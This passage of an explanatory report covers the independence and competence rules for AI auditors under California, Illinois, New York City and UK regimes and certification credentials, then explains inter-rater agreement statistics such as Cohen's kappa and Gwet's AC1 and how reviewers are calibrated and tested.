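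This is about as close as any of these laws comes to requiring evidence that reviewers agree. An auditor would have to describe the basis for a claim that its reviewers reach the same verdict nine times out of ten only if it advertised that claim. The law also allows auditors to redact trade secrets from the procedure. The 2025 draft would have required more detail, enough for a third party to assess whether the auditor followed accepted best practice.

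Registration involves no exam. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, must publish a prominent statement that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. The law makes each auditor responsible for ensuring that the people it assigns "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise that the subject requires. An audit of cancer denials would presumably need an oncologist. The agency can investigate only after it receives a report of a violation, so it might not discover that a team lacked one until someone complained.

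The auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That qualification is a partial concession to the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, which objected to the 2025 bill on the grounds that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for professional conduct and enough resources. Perhaps for the same reason, each report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence. If the insurer withheld its psychiatric files, the report would have to mention it.

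### Who may audit whom in California

AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of the laws discussed here. An auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would "reasonably be expected" to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. The auditor also may not evaluate its own work, so a consultancy that designed the insurer's appeals process could not audit that process.

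The employment rules bar an audit firm from assigning someone to an audit only if, in the past 12 months, that person held a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. A data scientist who helped build an insurer's denial system and left eight months ago couldn't be assigned to an audit of that system. A colleague who left the insurer's advertising department last week could join the audit team, unless the general rule on relationships kept him out.

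Moving from the auditor to the insurer is easier. People may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while they are participating in the audit. The law no longer stops them once the audit is over, so an auditor could apply to the insurer within days of signing a favourable report.

An earlier draft of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025, barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit. It also barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The committee said the purpose was to prevent "possible collusion". Before the bill passed, legislators removed the ban on later employment and limited the ban on auditing a former employer to people who had worked on the subject of the audit. Descriptions of the law that still mention a 12-month wait after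 an audit are out of date.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants separately. It deems an accountant or accounting firm to have met the independence rules for attestation or assurance work if they comply with the state's accountancy law and the professional and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. This also applies to the firm's employees, who may be data scientists with no accounting licence. A similar provision covers the required contents of reports.

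Accountants covered by the exemption still have their own rules on independence and competence, and a board that can discipline them. Oddly, they are also deemed to satisfy the duty to follow any further standards on independence or competence that the agency adopts. On a plain reading, if the agency later required audit firms to rotate their staff, accounting firms could carry on under their own profession's rules. The agency would refer violations by accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates them. Other auditors face removal from the register, after notice and a chance to put things right, and referral to the Attorney General.

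Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors are not allowed to retaliate against employees who do. Employees may be the most useful informants, since they are more likely than patients to know if a partner in the firm was discussing a job with the insurer during the audit.

### When the register opens

AB 1405 requires the agency to set up the register by 1 January 2029. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which the governor signed on 18 September, moves that deadline forward to 1 December 2027. The Mondaq summary of the laws gives the December date in one place and 1 May 2027 in another, but the May date is for a different task, publishing criteria for the higher tier of auditors under SB 813.

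The order doesn't change the date when registration becomes compulsory, so for 13 months auditors will be able to register while unregistered competitors can still lawfully sell covered audits.

### California's higher tier

SB 813 allows the same agency to designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, and documents that allow the agency to verify its application. An official has to review this material and make a decision, so designation involves more scrutiny than a register entry.

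The agency has not yet decided what standard applicants must meet. The law requires it to consider, at least, whether an applicant assesses risks and identifies the methods behind its assessment, has staff with sufficient technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses, including in its operations and management. An IVO may accept market rates from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the findings.

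Under SB 813, the agency could ask applicants to show how closely their reviewers agree on a reference set, but it would not have to. The metrics that applicants must submit would be a natural place for this. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies that IVOs will assess are guaranteed a part in shaping the criteria. It consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations, among others, "as appropriate", and people affected by AI decisions have no guaranteed place.

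An IVO can lose its designation, and the agency must have procedures for considering conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must also report every year on changes in its governance policies or funding that affect its independence. These reports could reveal that an IVO is gradually becoming dependent on one client, which a check at the time of application would miss.

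Companies don't have to use an IVO, and their main legal incentive to do so is modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The 2025 version would have given certified systems a rebuttable presumption against liability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That would have made a certificate far more valuable to the company, and a lenient certifier more attractive.

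Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the researchers behind *Going pro?*, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. California may be heading that way, since the recommendations in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would make independent oversight of AI companies mandatory.

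### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits for longer than either state. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of exercising "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition includes no test of skill and no cooling-off period, so a statistician who had never worked on the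 tool could leave the vendor one day and start the audit the next.

The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group it selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, then

impact ratio for women = 30% / 40% = 0.75

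Because the rules fix the formula, two auditors with the same data should get nearly the same answer, though they have some discretion, such as whether to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Consistency is easy to achieve here only because the auditor never has to judge whether a particular candidate deserved the job. No such formula exists for deciding whether a patient needed a scan. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

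Compliance has been hard to establish. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to candidates from 13. The others may not have been breaking the law, because employers have a good deal of discretion over whether their tools fall under it. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no covered tool or is ignoring its duties.

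In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A potential case is a weaker finding than a confirmed one, but the difference is still large, and neither group had an obvious financial reason to favour the companies.

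### Britain starts with the profession

The UK has no general requirement for companies to have their AI systems audited, and no compulsory register of AI auditors. The 2025 roadmap chose to start with individual professionals rather than the accreditation of firms, and there is a practical case for that. An accreditor needs an agreed standard to check a firm against, but assurance firms sell services as different as bias testing and governance reviews. A code of ethics can cover the people who do all of this work before anyone has agreed on how to do each job.

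The British approach does not yet bind anyone. Until the BCS-led consortium finishes its competency framework, employers can't use it to tell a capable auditor from one who only seems capable, and nobody can say whether the eventual assessment will include practical cases. Illinois, by contrast, has compulsory audits due in 2028 but no recognised profession to carry them out.

### What personal credentials test

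People can already pay to take an exam to show that they can audit AI. Two of the better-known exams come from PECB, a company that certifies people against management standards, and ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors.

PECB's exam for people who audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 is open-book and multiple-choice, with some questions based on short scenarios. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor*, a candidate who passes the exam and accepts PECB's rules and code of ethics can obtain the provisional title. According to the badge's description, it "proves" that the holder has the necessary expertise to audit AI management systems, even though the holder may never have taken part in an audit. The full lead auditor title also requires work experience and a record of hours spent on audits.

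According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, a panel based the exam's competency domains on the skills each job requires and the results of a survey. The scheme also certifies lead implementers, who help companies set up the systems that auditors examine. One body can reasonably examine both groups, but neither certificate would stop someone from setting up an insurer's system and then offering to audit it, so the rules on certifiers have to prevent that.

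PECB lists accreditations to ISO/IEC 17024 from four bodies, including UKAS. This seems to conflict with the British government's finding in September 2025 that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certifications in AI assurance. The explanation may be that an accreditation covers only particular schemes and UKAS had not assessed the AI scheme. An insurer choosing an auditor should check that the accreditation covers the auditor's specific certificate.

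ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit credential is for existing auditors, who must already hold a qualification such as ISACA's certificate for information systems auditors or a recognised accounting qualification. The two-and-a-half-hour exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques. Holders have therefore shown some knowledge of auditing, but the entry requirement doesn't cover knowledge of medicine, lending or hiring.

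Neither exam tests candidates by having them score real decisions and comparing their scores with settled verdicts. A good multiple-choice question can test whether a candidate knows that an insurer shouldn't pick the denials for its own audit, but not whether she would spot a wrongful denial. Two people could also pass by answering the easy questions correctly and still disagree on all the difficult ones, so holding the same certificate doesn't show whether they would reach the same verdict on a file.

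### How the regimes compare

The laws define independence more closely than any other safeguard, but they focus mainly on current financial ties. In the table, "none" means there is no such requirement. For ISO/IEC 42006, "no heading" means no clause heading in the final draft names the subject.

| Regime | Domain knowledge | Agreement test | Independence | Rotation | Affected-user seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
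| ISO/IEC 42006 | Generic and specific technical competence | No heading | Conflict-of-interest clause, added to the bans in ISO/IEC 17021-1 | No heading | No heading |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of engaging frontier safety experts | None | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on results | None | None |
| California AB 1405 | Team must collectively have the expertise that the subject requires | None; auditor describes the basis for any reliability claims | No impairing ties or self-review; 12-month gap for some former employees; separate rules for accountants | None | None |
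| California SB 813 | Staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | None; applicant submits its metrics and methods | No dependence on the assessed company; pay can't depend on results | None | None; agency consults consumer and labour groups "as appropriate" |
| New York City Local Law 144 | None | None; rules fix the calculation | No involvement with the tool; no job or financial interest during the audit | None | None |
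| UK roadmap | Skills framework in preparation | Undecided | Code of ethics in preparation | Undecided | Undecided |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor exam | AI management systems and auditing; no sector knowledge | None | Code of ethics | None | None |
| ISACA's AI audit credential | AI and auditing; no sector knowledge | None | Code of ethics | None | None |

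## How is agreement between reviewers measured?

None of the laws, standards or credentials described so far includes an agreement test, so a certifier who wanted to add one would have to choose a statistic. The common ones can give very different scores for the same verdicts.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of files on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose again that 40 of the insurer's 200 denials are wrongful, this time according to a reference panel of senior physicians. A reviewer who marks every file "justified" without opening it will agree with the panel on 80% of the files.

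In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, Bland makes the same point with four imaginary observers. Observer A says "yes" to 20 cases out of 100. Observer B agrees with A on 80 of the cases, and so does Observer C, who says "no" to everything. Observer D's answers are statistically unrelated to A's, yet the two agree on 68 cases. B and C have the same raw agreement with A, even though only B's answers are related to A's.

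### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (1960) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. Suppose a candidate for certification judges the 200 denials, with these results.

| | Panel: wrongful | Panel: justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: wrongful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Candidate: justified | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The chance term depends only on the totals. The candidate says "wrongful" for 25% of the files and the panel for 20%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "wrongful" on 25% × 20% = 5% of the files, and both would say "justified" on 75% × 80% = 60%. Then

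- observed agreement = (30 + 140) / 200 = 0.85
- chance agreement = 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65
- kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57

The denominator is the largest improvement over chance that any pair could achieve, and the candidate achieved 57% of it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The reviewer who marks everything "justified" scores 0, because observed agreement and chance agreement are then both 0.80. In Bland's example, B scores 0.37, and C and D score 0. Whether 0.57 is good enough depends on the pass mark, which is a separate decision.

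### How precise is the figure?

Another 200 denials would have given a somewhat different kappa. Bland gives a simple standard error, in which n is the number of files:

standard error = √[observed × (1 − observed) / (n × (1 − chance)²)] = √[0.85 × 0.15 / (200 × 0.35²)] = 0.072

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.43 to 0.71. This is wide, given that the candidate spent 50 hours reading files at 15 minutes each. Halving the width would take about 800 files.

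The simple formula treats chance agreement as known, although it is estimated from the same 200 files. Gwet's (2008) *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* gives a fuller formula that allows for this. For the candidate's table, the fuller formula gives 0.069 instead of 0.072, which hardly matters.

Neither formula is reliable for a short test in which most files belong to one category. Gwet simulated pairs of raters judging cases, 95% of which belonged to one category. With 20 cases, the true variance of kappa was almost five times what the fuller formula gave on average, so the confidence intervals would have been far too narrow. With 100 cases, the true and estimated variances were close.

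The interval also accounts only for chance in which files were sampled. Gwet's formulas treat the reviewers as fixed, so the insurer can't use this interval to predict how closely a different pair of physicians would agree.

### What happens when wrongful denials are rarer?

Now suppose the candidate takes a second test of 200 denials, of which only 16 are wrongful. The candidate's sensitivity is still 75% and specificity is still 87.5%. The last row gives AC1, Gwet's alternative to kappa.

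| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "wrongful" | 30 | 12 |
| Candidate alone says "wrongful" | 20 | 23 |
| Panel alone says "wrongful" | 10 | 4 |
| Both say "justified" | 140 | 161 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.865 |
| Chance agreement | 0.65 | 0.773 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| AC1 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Observed agreement rises because the candidate is better at recognising justified denials, and the second test has more of them. Chance agreement rises more, since two people who both say "justified" most of the time will often agree by chance. The candidate's margin over chance therefore shrinks from 0.20 to 0.092, while the largest possible margin shrinks only from 0.35 to 0.227. The estimate is also less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.61 by the simple formula and 0.23 to 0.58 by the fuller one.

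Bland gives a formula for two observers who are each right with the same probability, whatever the true answer. The figures below apply it to two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, with AC1 added for comparison.

| Share of denials that are wrongful | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
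| 8% | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

A certifier can't compare kappas from tests with different shares of wrongful denials, or use a kappa from an exam with extra AI errors to predict the kappa on live files. Bland warns that adding cases from a rare category makes kappa higher than it would be in the ordinary population.

### Is this a flaw in kappa?

Researchers have complained for decades that kappa can be near zero even when agreement is high. The problem comes up often in AI research. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models on one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation cases are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement and AC1 among its main measures.

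Gwet thinks that kappa defines chance agreement wrongly. Its chance term treats every verdict as a possible guess, made at the rate at which the reviewer usually gives that verdict. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this an "always guess" model and summarises Gwet's objection that if two experts put most cases in one category because most cases belong there, kappa does not count that knowledge towards their agreement.

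AC1 starts from a different picture, in which a reviewer knows the answer to most files and tosses a coin for the rest. If at least one of two reviewers is tossing a coin, they will agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often they do so, and Gwet estimates it from the mix of verdicts as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of files that the two reviewers call "wrongful". This equals 1 when the verdicts split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Multiplying by one half gives

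chance agreement for AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

In the first test, p is 22.5% and AC1's chance term is 0.349. In the second, p is 12.75% and the chance term is 0.222. AC1's chance term falls as wrongful denials become rarer, whereas kappa's rises, so the two coefficients move in opposite directions. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term can't exceed 0.5, even if some reviewers classify cases entirely at random.

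In Gwet's simulations, with 95% of cases in one category and each rater guessing 5% of the time, kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and AC1 less than 1% below it. AC1 became popular after *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, tried both coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients.

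Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They give the simulations little weight because Gwet defined "true" reliability within the same model of knowing and guessing that produced AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it. They also point out that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two unrelated reviewers would be expected to *disagree*, so it is odd to subtract it from agreement. In one of their examples, two reviewers each say "yes" to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because they never say "no" to the same case. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

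A more practical concern for the insurer is that AC1 can favor a reviewer who never flags a wrongful denial. On the second test, a reviewer who marks every file "justified" agrees with the panel on 184 of 200 files and has an AC1 of 0.91. The candidate who read the files and caught 12 of the 16 wrongful denials has an AC1 of 0.83. Kappa is 0 for the first reviewer and 0.41 for the candidate.

This reviewer neither knows the answer nor guesses at random, so a defender of AC1 could fairly say that its model doesn't apply. But a certifier can't assume that reviewers fit the model, because one who is tired or wants to please the insurer may well say "justified" by default.

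So kappa's dependence on prevalence is inconvenient but reasonable for this purpose, and the zeros in the AI studies look less paradoxical as a result. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms, kappa fell to 0.000 where one annotator had given the more common answer every time. Such data can't show whether that annotator can recognise the rarer category. Adding cases from that category helps with this, but changing the coefficient doesn't.

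Certifiers can do that because they choose the exam files. If half the denials were wrongful and the candidate's skill were unchanged, kappa and AC1 would both be about 0.63. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, works through a fairly balanced table with raw agreement of 75%, and its formulas for five coefficients give values between 0.49 and 0.52. The dispute matters far more on live files, where nobody can choose how many denials are wrongful.

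### Which measure fits which scores?

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers who sort files into unordered categories. The intraclass correlation is a similar measure for numerical scores, and the other measures below extend kappa to other kinds of scores.

| Scores | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered grades, two reviewers | Weighted kappa | 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement) |
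| Categories, three or more reviewers | Fleiss' kappa | (average agreement between pairs − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict |
| Some scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement) |
| Numbers, such as 0 to 100 | Intraclass correlation | Variance between files / (variance between files + variance between reviewers + leftover variance) |

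*Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose a candidate and the panel grade the same 100 denials as "justified", "doubtful" or "wrongful". The candidate's totals are 58, 26 and 16, and the panel's are 60, 24 and 16. They agree exactly on 74 files and differ by one grade on the other 26. Ordinary kappa counts all 26 as full disagreements and comes to 0.54. Linear weights count a two-grade difference as twice as bad as a one-grade difference, which gives 0.65. Quadratic weights count it as four times as bad, which gives 0.77.

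The same verdicts can therefore show mediocre or quite good agreement depending on the weights, so the certifier should choose the weights before seeing any scores. Standard weights may also be unsuitable because they treat every one-grade disagreement as equally serious. If the insurer pays only for denials graded "wrongful", confusing "doubtful" with "wrongful" can leave a patient untreated, while confusing "justified" with "doubtful" changes nothing. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that valid use of weighted kappa requires at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on how many grades the scale has. A narrow confidence interval would require more.

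Fleiss' kappa is calculated from agreement between pairs of reviewers. If two of three reviewers call a denial "wrongful", one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the file scores one third. Suppose all three say "wrongful" on 20 of the 200 files, two do on 15, one does on 25 and none does on 140. The average agreement is 0.867. About 19.2% of verdicts are "wrongful", so chance agreement is 0.192² + 0.808² = 0.690, and kappa is again 0.57.

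Fleiss' kappa averages over pairs of reviewers, so close agreement between two can hide a third who often disagrees with them. It's therefore worth calculating kappa for each pair as well. Where reviewers choose among several categories, such as different reasons for overturning a denial, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking the kappa of each category. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula in several software packages is invalid for confidence intervals. One alternative is the jackknife, which recalculates kappa with each file left out in turn and uses the spread of the results to estimate its variance.

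Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of reviewers and allows for missing scores, such as when a reviewer is ill for a week and misses 30 files. It uses every file that at least two people scored and drops the rest. For the candidate's first test, which has no missing scores, alpha is 0.57, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Analysts must leave missing scores blank. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn against entering them as zeros, which in the insurer's case would turn an unread file into a verdict of "justified". Alpha can't correct for reviewers skipping difficult files, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

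The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of how much harm a denial could do. If the variance between files is 300, the variance between reviewers is 40 and the leftover variance is 60, the correlation is 300 / (300 + 40 + 60) = 0.75. This version, one of several, measures absolute agreement, so a reviewer who always scores ten points higher than a colleague lowers the result. That difference would not affect an ordinary correlation.

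Skewed scores are a problem here as well. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated AI summaries of legal cases from 1 to 5 and gave almost everything a 4 or 5. On one question both gave a 5 every time, so the measures based on variance were undefined because the scores did not vary between items.

### What should a report of agreement contain?

The most useful thing a certifier can publish is the full table of verdicts, since readers can calculate nearly everything else from it. A kappa alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a reviewer makes. For example, a second candidate might take the first test, catch 24 of the 40 wrongful denials and wrongly object to 10 of the 160 justified ones. This candidate's kappa would also be 0.57, but six more patients would go without treatment the insurer owed them than with the first candidate.

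The report should therefore give sensitivity and specificity whenever there are settled panel verdicts to compare with, although both rates also assume that those verdicts are correct. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) does something similar for AI systems that screen research papers. It measures agreement with AC1 and separately counts the relevant papers each system wrongly excluded, because two systems with similar overall scores can differ greatly in that count.

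Each figure needs an interval. For the original candidate's first test, the report might give

- wrongful denials, according to the panel: 40 of 200 (20%)
- sensitivity: 75% (95% interval 59% to 87%)
- specificity: 87.5% (81% to 92%)
- kappa: 0.57 (0.43 to 0.71)

On the second test, with 16 wrongful denials, the interval for sensitivity would stretch from 48% to 93%.

The report should also describe how the certifier selected the files, because 20% might be the insurer's real rate of wrongful denials or a share the certifier chose for the exam. If some reviewers missed files, it should list how many and which.

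Certifiers should name their main coefficient before the test, because different coefficients can give very different scores for the same ratings. In a worked example by Menzner and Leidner, three annotators tagged four news sentences using a list of 31 types of bias. A coefficient of the same kind as Fleiss' kappa came to 0.23, while AC1 came to 0.90. Dropping the 20 types that nobody had used cut AC1 to 0.65 and left the other coefficient unchanged. A certifier using AC1 could therefore raise its reviewers' score by adding categories that nobody would use. Four sentences are too few to judge those annotators, but unused categories would also raise AC1 in a longer test.

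Reporting a second coefficient is still a useful check if it comes with its own name and scale. The verbal labels for values of kappa don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

Live files usually have no settled verdicts, so sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated when two certified reviewers check each other's work. The reviewers can instead report agreement separately for each verdict. If the first table showed two such reviewers, they would have given 50 + 40 = 90 "wrongful" verdicts between them, and 60 of those would have matched, for an agreement of 67%. Agreement on "justified" would be 280 out of 310, or 90%. With the counts from the second test, agreement on "wrongful" would drop to 24 out of 51, or 47%, even though raw agreement was higher.

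## How are reviewers trained on a rubric, and what score should they have to reach?

Written rules alone don't make people judge alike, so reviewers of AI decisions would need to calibrate their judgments on settled cases and then pass a test.

Much of the practical knowledge about training reviewers and setting a passing score comes from education. In the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, trained raters scored videos of lessons taught by about 3,000 American teachers. In *Foundations of Observation*, Joe, Tocci and colleagues (2013) explain how their team at ETS, a testing organisation, built the scoring system, and advise school districts on building their own. They concede that the research behind their recommendations is limited, so the advice is best read as the judgment of experienced practitioners.

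### Calibrating the insurer's panel

The first step is to write the rubric. MET's developers cut anything that a rater couldn't judge from 15 to 30 minutes of video, and the insurer should leave out anything that a reviewer can't judge from the file. Suppose the policy covers an MRI scan for back pain only after physiotherapy has failed. Under the first draft of the rubric, a denial is wrongful if the patient had "completed six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement".

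Senior physicians then build the reference set. In MET's version, experts called master coders score each case alone and record the evidence for each score. They then meet in pairs to agree on a score and write down the reason for it. If they can't agree, the case goes to a second group. Joe and colleagues also recommend changing the pairs regularly. Two coders who always work together may drift away from the rubric in the same direction, or the more assertive one may always get their way, and in both cases their agreement would look excellent.

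They consider 50 to 75 coded videos generally enough for examples and practice. A certifier needs more, because the exam requires files that trainees haven't seen. If two physicians each spend 15 minutes on every file, a 200-file exam takes 100 hours of their combined time, not including time to discuss disagreements.

Next, the trainer explains anchor cases, which are examples of each verdict. Some should be obvious, and others should be borderline, such as a denial that is only just wrongful, so that trainees learn where one verdict ends and another begins.

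Trainees then score practice files independently. MET's raters also kept a "trigger list" of things unrelated to the teaching that might raise or lower their scores. A physician who thinks a certain clinic orders too many scans could put that clinic on her list. MET didn't test whether raters had absorbed this part of the training, so it is hard to know how much it helped.

Suppose the trainees compare verdicts on an MRI denial, and five call it wrongful while three call it justified. The patient gave up physiotherapy after four weeks because it made the pain worse, and the rubric doesn't cover that. The master coders also discussed the scores they agreed on, to check that they had the same reasons, and trainees could usefully do the same.

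The pattern of disagreements can show which part of a rubric needs work. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reanalyses a study in which two neurologists, in Winnipeg and New Orleans, sorted the same records into "certain", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful" multiple sclerosis. They agreed on only 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of 0.21. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the patients certain cases, while the New Orleans neurologist called 44 certain. Of their 85 disagreements, 38 were between "certain" and "probable", and treating those two grades as one raises kappa to 0.33. A trainer with these figures would start by defining when a diagnosis counts as certain.

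The insurer's panel now revises its rubric so that stopping physiotherapy on medical grounds counts as a failure. Someone has to recheck every reference case the change affects, or the exam will still be based on a rule the panel has dropped.

The exam uses files that candidates have not seen. Joe and colleagues recommend using borderline cases only for training, not in the certification test. This is fair to candidates, since experts may disagree about the answers, but the denials that patients dispute are probably often borderline. If so, a reviewer's agreement on live files would be lower than her exam score, and a certifier who follows the advice should say so when publishing scores.

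After certification, the organiser monitors reviewers with settled cases hidden among the live files, and retrains or suspends those who drift.

### Pass marks for watching teachers

The MET project certified raters by how often their scores matched the master coders' scores, which is simpler than using kappa. Each observation instrument had its own test.

The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) rates 12 aspects of teaching from 1 to 7. Its developers initially required 80% of a candidate's scores for a 15-minute video to be within one point of the correct score. They later reduced this to 70% to let more people pass. The Framework for Teaching, which has a four-point scale, required at least 50% of scores to match exactly and allowed no more than 25% to be off by two or three points.

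Under the CLASS rule, a rater who gave everything a 4 could pass a test made up mostly of average lessons, because a 4 is within one point whenever the correct score is 3, 4 or 5. Joe and colleagues warn about raters who play safe in this way, and recommend also requiring a minimum share of exact matches. The insurer's panel would have the same problem if a certifier gave credit for near misses on a scale of "justified", "doubtful" and "wrongful", because a reviewer could call every file "doubtful".

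MET lowered some pass marks because it had to score many videos in time for its analysis. More of the certified raters then needed help with the calibration tests they had to pass before scoring any study videos. An audit with a filing deadline would put a certifier under similar pressure, which is a good reason to set the pass mark before anyone knows how many candidates have failed.

First-time pass rates can be fairly high even under the stricter rule. On a test that required 80% of scores to be within one point on a seven-point classroom scale, 71% of 2,093 raters passed at the first attempt. The other 600 or so had completed the training but couldn't yet score to the required standard.

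Raters who failed MET's test reviewed all the training material and took a second version of the test. They weren't told which parts they had got wrong, partly to protect the answers and partly because people who hear that they are weak on one aspect tend to study only that one and then do badly on others. Anyone who failed twice could not score for the project.

Excluding reviewers who fail is harder when there are few of them. Joe and colleagues discuss rural schools where the only principal fails the test, and suggest sending a second observer into the classroom or having one watch a recording. If the insurer's only child psychiatrist failed, a certified psychiatrist from elsewhere could reread the files she reviewed until she passed.

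Most MET raters only had to give scores, but their supervisors also had to justify each score or explain why the next higher or lower one would be wrong. Asking for reasons would be even more useful on the insurer's exam, where candidates choose between two verdicts and can get about half right by guessing.

### How short can the test be, and how long does it last?

Having experts set the correct scores for an exam is expensive, so certifiers will want short exams. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters score 75 essays from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. The raters then scored another 100 essays as they would on the job. Experts had already set the correct scores for both sets.

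Raters who did well on the first set tended to do well on the second, which is some evidence that such tests measure a skill that carries over to the work. A test of only 10 essays gave the same pass-or-fail result as the full 75 essays 87% of the time, which means that about six of the 45 raters would have had a different result. The longer test also misclassifies some raters, so the comparison doesn't show how many raters either test classified correctly.

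Ricker-Pedley also tried a rule that allowed raters no scores far from the correct one. It tracked later exact agreement better, but on short tests it classified raters much less accurately. If a certifier failed any reviewer who made one terrible mistake on a 10-file exam, the result would depend heavily on whether the exam happened to include the one file she would get badly wrong.

*Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) studied how long calibration lasts. Each of 46 raters scored up to 630 essays, and the effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. Wendler and colleagues concluded that GRE raters may not need to recalibrate daily. But these raters were already experienced, and the mix of scores may not have matched live work. Three days is also a short time compared with the term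 of a panel that might sit all year.

Training may even make up for a lack of experience. In a study of another writing test, 14 newly trained raters who had passed an accuracy threshold gave scores with about the same average, spread and reliability as those of 16 experts. But most educated adults already know something about writing, so the equivalent for the insurer is a doctor learning to apply a coverage rubric within her own specialty.

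### How to notice drift

Drift is a gradual change in how strictly or accurately people score. To detect it in one person, Joe and colleagues recommend periodically giving that person cases that an expert has already checked. On the insurer's panel, these cases should look exactly like the others, or reviewers will take extra care over them.

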